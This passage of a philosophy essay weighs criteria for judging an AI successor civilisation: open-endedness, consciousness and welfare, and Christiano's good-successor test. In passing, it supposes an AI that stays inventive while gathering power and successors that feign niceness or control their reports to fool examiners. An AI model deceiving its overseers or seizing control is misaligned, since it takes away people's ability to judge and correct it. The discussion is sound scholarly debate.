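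Yudkowsky's argument applies to the replaying mind but doesn't obviously apply to the finished civilisation. At one work a day, the civilisation's library would last about 27,000 years. Its members live for a thousand years, so each could get through less than 4 per cent of it. Boredom depends on what is new to the person, and the whole library is new to a newborn member. A young member who read it in order of difficulty would find it both novel and learnable for life, so the civilisation passes the test for every individual even though it fails as a whole. If its members lived for a million years, they would run out of new works, and Yudkowsky's argument would then apply to them directly.

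How the members came to be content also matters. *against against boredom*, a post on LessWrong, argues that editing boredom out of people would serve their feelings at the expense of their well-being, and that it would be better to fill the world with interesting things. The finished civilisation's contentment looks healthy if its members are happy because the library is rich, but we have reason to distrust it if they altered themselves to stop being bored.

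On the account in Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015), people with nothing left to discover can still achieve things. This answers an objection that might come from perfectionists, who hold that a good life consists in developing and using one's abilities. Bradford's account requires a difficult process that competently produces its result, but the result need not be the first of its kind, so learning a hard violin concerto is an achievement even for the thousandth person who does it. Aristotle went further in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he thought it reasonable that people who have knowledge spend their time more pleasantly than those still looking for it. The finished civilisation does lose the special achievement of discovering something first, and perfectionists will disagree about how large that loss is.

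The Saturation View suggests a different loss. Each generation draws on the same works, so later lives resemble earlier ones and add less and less to the total value. This is a reason to think an equally happy and just civilisation that kept inventing would be better, but it doesn't make the finished one unacceptable.

One could also worry about safety, because a civilisation that has stopped inventing may not cope with a new disease or an approaching asteroid. To cope, it needs the ability to invent when necessary, which it could keep without using, just as a fire brigade can still be good after a year without a call. The measures record what a civilisation produces, so they can't distinguish an unused ability from a lost one.

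Most people would easily choose to hand the world to the finished civilisation over the empty society or the cruel one. A criterion that rejects the first and accepts the other two is badly wrong. Yudkowsky adds that only some humans want the future to be greater than the past. The demand for endless expansion attracts successionists because it doesn't mention our species, but if Yudkowsky is right, it may itself be a taste particular to some humans.

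### Adding further conditions

Faggella always proposed expansion together with consciousness. Adding conditions one at a time shows how much each contributes.

| Condition for acceptance | Empty society | Cruel civilisation | Finished civilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-endedness | Acceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Open-endedness and consciousness | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
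| Open-endedness, consciousness and good lives for all | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Consciousness and good lives for all | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Acceptable |

Faggella's two traits rule out the empty society but not the cruel one. Adding a condition on welfare rules out both. Once consciousness and welfare are required, also requiring open-endedness changes only the judgement of the finished civilisation, and most people would say it makes that judgement worse. Open-endedness could still help choose between two civilisations that were equally happy and just.

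In his own sketch of a worthwhile future, Yudkowsky asks for sentient beings with enjoyable experiences that don't simply repeat, that connect to something beyond pleasant feelings, and that involve learning, discovery and free choice. Open-endedness is relevant to repetition and discovery but not to the other requirements.

Instead of using a list of conditions, one could multiply a score for welfare by a score for expansion. The welfare score then determines whether the result is positive or negative, and a higher expansion score makes it larger in either direction, so a cruel civilisation gets worse as it becomes more inventive. Suppose that a successor has an expansion score of 10 and that its members' welfare will be either +1 or −1. If the chance of +1 is 60 per cent, the expected result is (0.6 − 0.4) × 10 = 2, which beats a finished civilisation with an expansion score of 1 and a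 certain welfare of +1. If the chance is 54 per cent, the expected result is 0.8, and the finished civilisation is better. Reducing the chance of good welfare by a tenth therefore reverses the decision, while reducing the expansion score by a tenth only lowers the original result from 2 to 1.8.

#### Christiano's test

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a different kind of test in "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?" (2018). He defines an aligned AI as one that tries to do what people want. He calls an unaligned AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. If extinction is worth 0 and the aligned future 1, the gamble is worth 0.9, so the successor's future must be worth more than 0.9. The finished civilisation would be much better than extinction,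 but it might fall short of 0.9 if much of the best future's value comes from continuing discovery.

To find a successor that might qualify, Christiano imagines simulating evolution until a civilisation appears, then testing whether it would hand its own world to a civilisation it had simulated if the alternative were a serious risk of extinction. If every civilisation did this, they would in effect swap worlds, which he thinks is better than each of them running the risk. A civilisation that handed control to just anyone would undermine the scheme, so the candidate must also be selective about its own successors. Christiano calls the proposal insane and hopelessly impractical as a way to build AI. He uses it to argue that some unaligned successors would be good, but he still prefers aligned AI because it gives people time to think before they make irreversible decisions.

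The test assesses how a candidate treats others when it has something to lose, rather than what it makes, as the measures do. The cruel civilisation would presumably fail, because its owners give nothing up. The finished one could well pass. The empty society might pass too, since a program can follow a generous policy without feeling anything. Christiano would be less troubled by that than Faggella. He distinguishes an AI whose preferences lead to good outcomes from an AI that can itself be harmed or benefited, and thinks the first property matters more in the long run. An unconscious successor that cared for conscious beings could produce a very good future, but Bostrom's society would still be worthless because it contains no conscious beings.

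*Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, a 2023 commentary written partly with language models, observes that Christiano's essay relies heavily on the word "nice" without defining it precisely, and that a simulated civilisation might pretend to be nice. A guest essay that Forethought published in June 2026, on handing important moral decisions to AI, considers another character trait, whether the AIs would reflect enough on ethics. Niceness and reflectiveness are harder to define than novelty, but they are much closer to what people want to know about a successor.

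### A score, a threshold or a warning sign

How valid a measure of open-endedness must be depends on what people use it for. If they use it as a score to maximise, it has to rank every pair of candidates correctly, including extreme ones unlike anything we have judged before. Maximising leads people to those extremes, where Schmidhuber's compression progress went wrong. The examples of the empty society and the cruel civilisation rule out this use, because either society's score could rise without limit while the society got no better.

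A threshold is less demanding than a ranking, because the measure only has to put each candidate on the correct side of a line. A requirement of at least one important discovery per century would treat a civilisation that makes ten the same as one that makes ten thousand, which also removes most of the reward for inflating the number. But a necessary condition has to be one that every good successor would meet, and a good civilisation that has finished making discoveries would not meet this one.

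The end of invention can be a useful warning sign even if open-endedness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a successor to be good. A warning sign only has to be more common among bad successors than good ones, and it leads to an investigation rather than a verdict. Suppose half of all possible successors are bad, and invention stops in 30 per cent of the bad ones and 10 per cent of the good ones. If a successor stops inventing, the chance that it is bad rises from 50 to 75 per cent, which is well worth investigating. If it keeps inventing, the chance falls only to about 44 per cent, which offers little reassurance.

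Yudkowsky's account of optimisers gives a reason to expect a link between open-endedness and value. An AI with one simple goal would do a lot of research while research still improved its methods, then settle into repeating the best one. But it would look most inventive in its early years, while it was gathering power, so the drop in inventiveness might come too late for anyone to act on it. A civilisation that had finished developing would show the same drop. Investigators would then need to find out whether it had stopped inventing by choice, because it had run out of ideas, or because something had damaged its ability to have them.

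Some of the measures would make better alarms than others. The novelty and learnability conditions might never trigger an alarm, because fluctuations as trivial as the concert attendance satisfy them. New activity would correctly fall to zero in the finished civilisation, but it can also shrink towards zero in one that keeps inventing and loses nothing.

### Assessing consciousness and welfare

If open-endedness is only a tie-breaker or an alarm, the decision about a successor rests mainly on whether the successors are conscious and how their lives go. Researchers have made progress on the first question but have no agreed test. In *Identifying Indicators of Consciousness in AI Systems*, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues (2025) use scientific theories of consciousness to derive features that one can look for in a machine. According to global workspace theory, for example, a mental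 content becomes conscious when a central workspace of limited capacity broadcasts it to many specialised processes, so an examiner can check whether an AI's architecture contains something like this workspace. This is better than asking the AI, because a system that has learnt from human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has any.

The method assumes that the right kind of computation could be enough for consciousness, which Seth denies. If examiners give his view and functionalism equal weight, they could hardly put the probability that a successor on ordinary computers is conscious above one half, even if it has every indicator on the list. Tom McClelland's *Agnosticism about Artificial Consciousness* (2025) argues more generally that we can't justify a verdict either way, because what we know about consciousness comes from living organisms and nobody has shown how far it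 applies to machines.

Some doubters of AI consciousness say that machines lack autopoiesis, which is Faggella's other trait. They mean it in the biologists' sense, which is narrower than his. Endless growth in Faggella's sense would not answer them, because a civilisation could grow that way on hardware that did not maintain itself. Schwitzgebel, in *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, sees no reason why consciousness should require autopoiesis in the biologists' sense, and describes a minimal AI system that he thinks would have it anyway.

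Welfare adds a further problem, because a being could be conscious of colours and sounds without anything feeling good or bad to it. A check for a global workspace wouldn't show which of its states, if any, were pleasant. We judge how other people feel from their behaviour, what they tell us and the biology we share. A successor could control its behaviour and reports, and any biology it had would differ from ours. Complete access to its memory and code would help examiners catch lies, but they still wouldn't know whether Seth or the functionalists were right, and their estimate would stay near one half.
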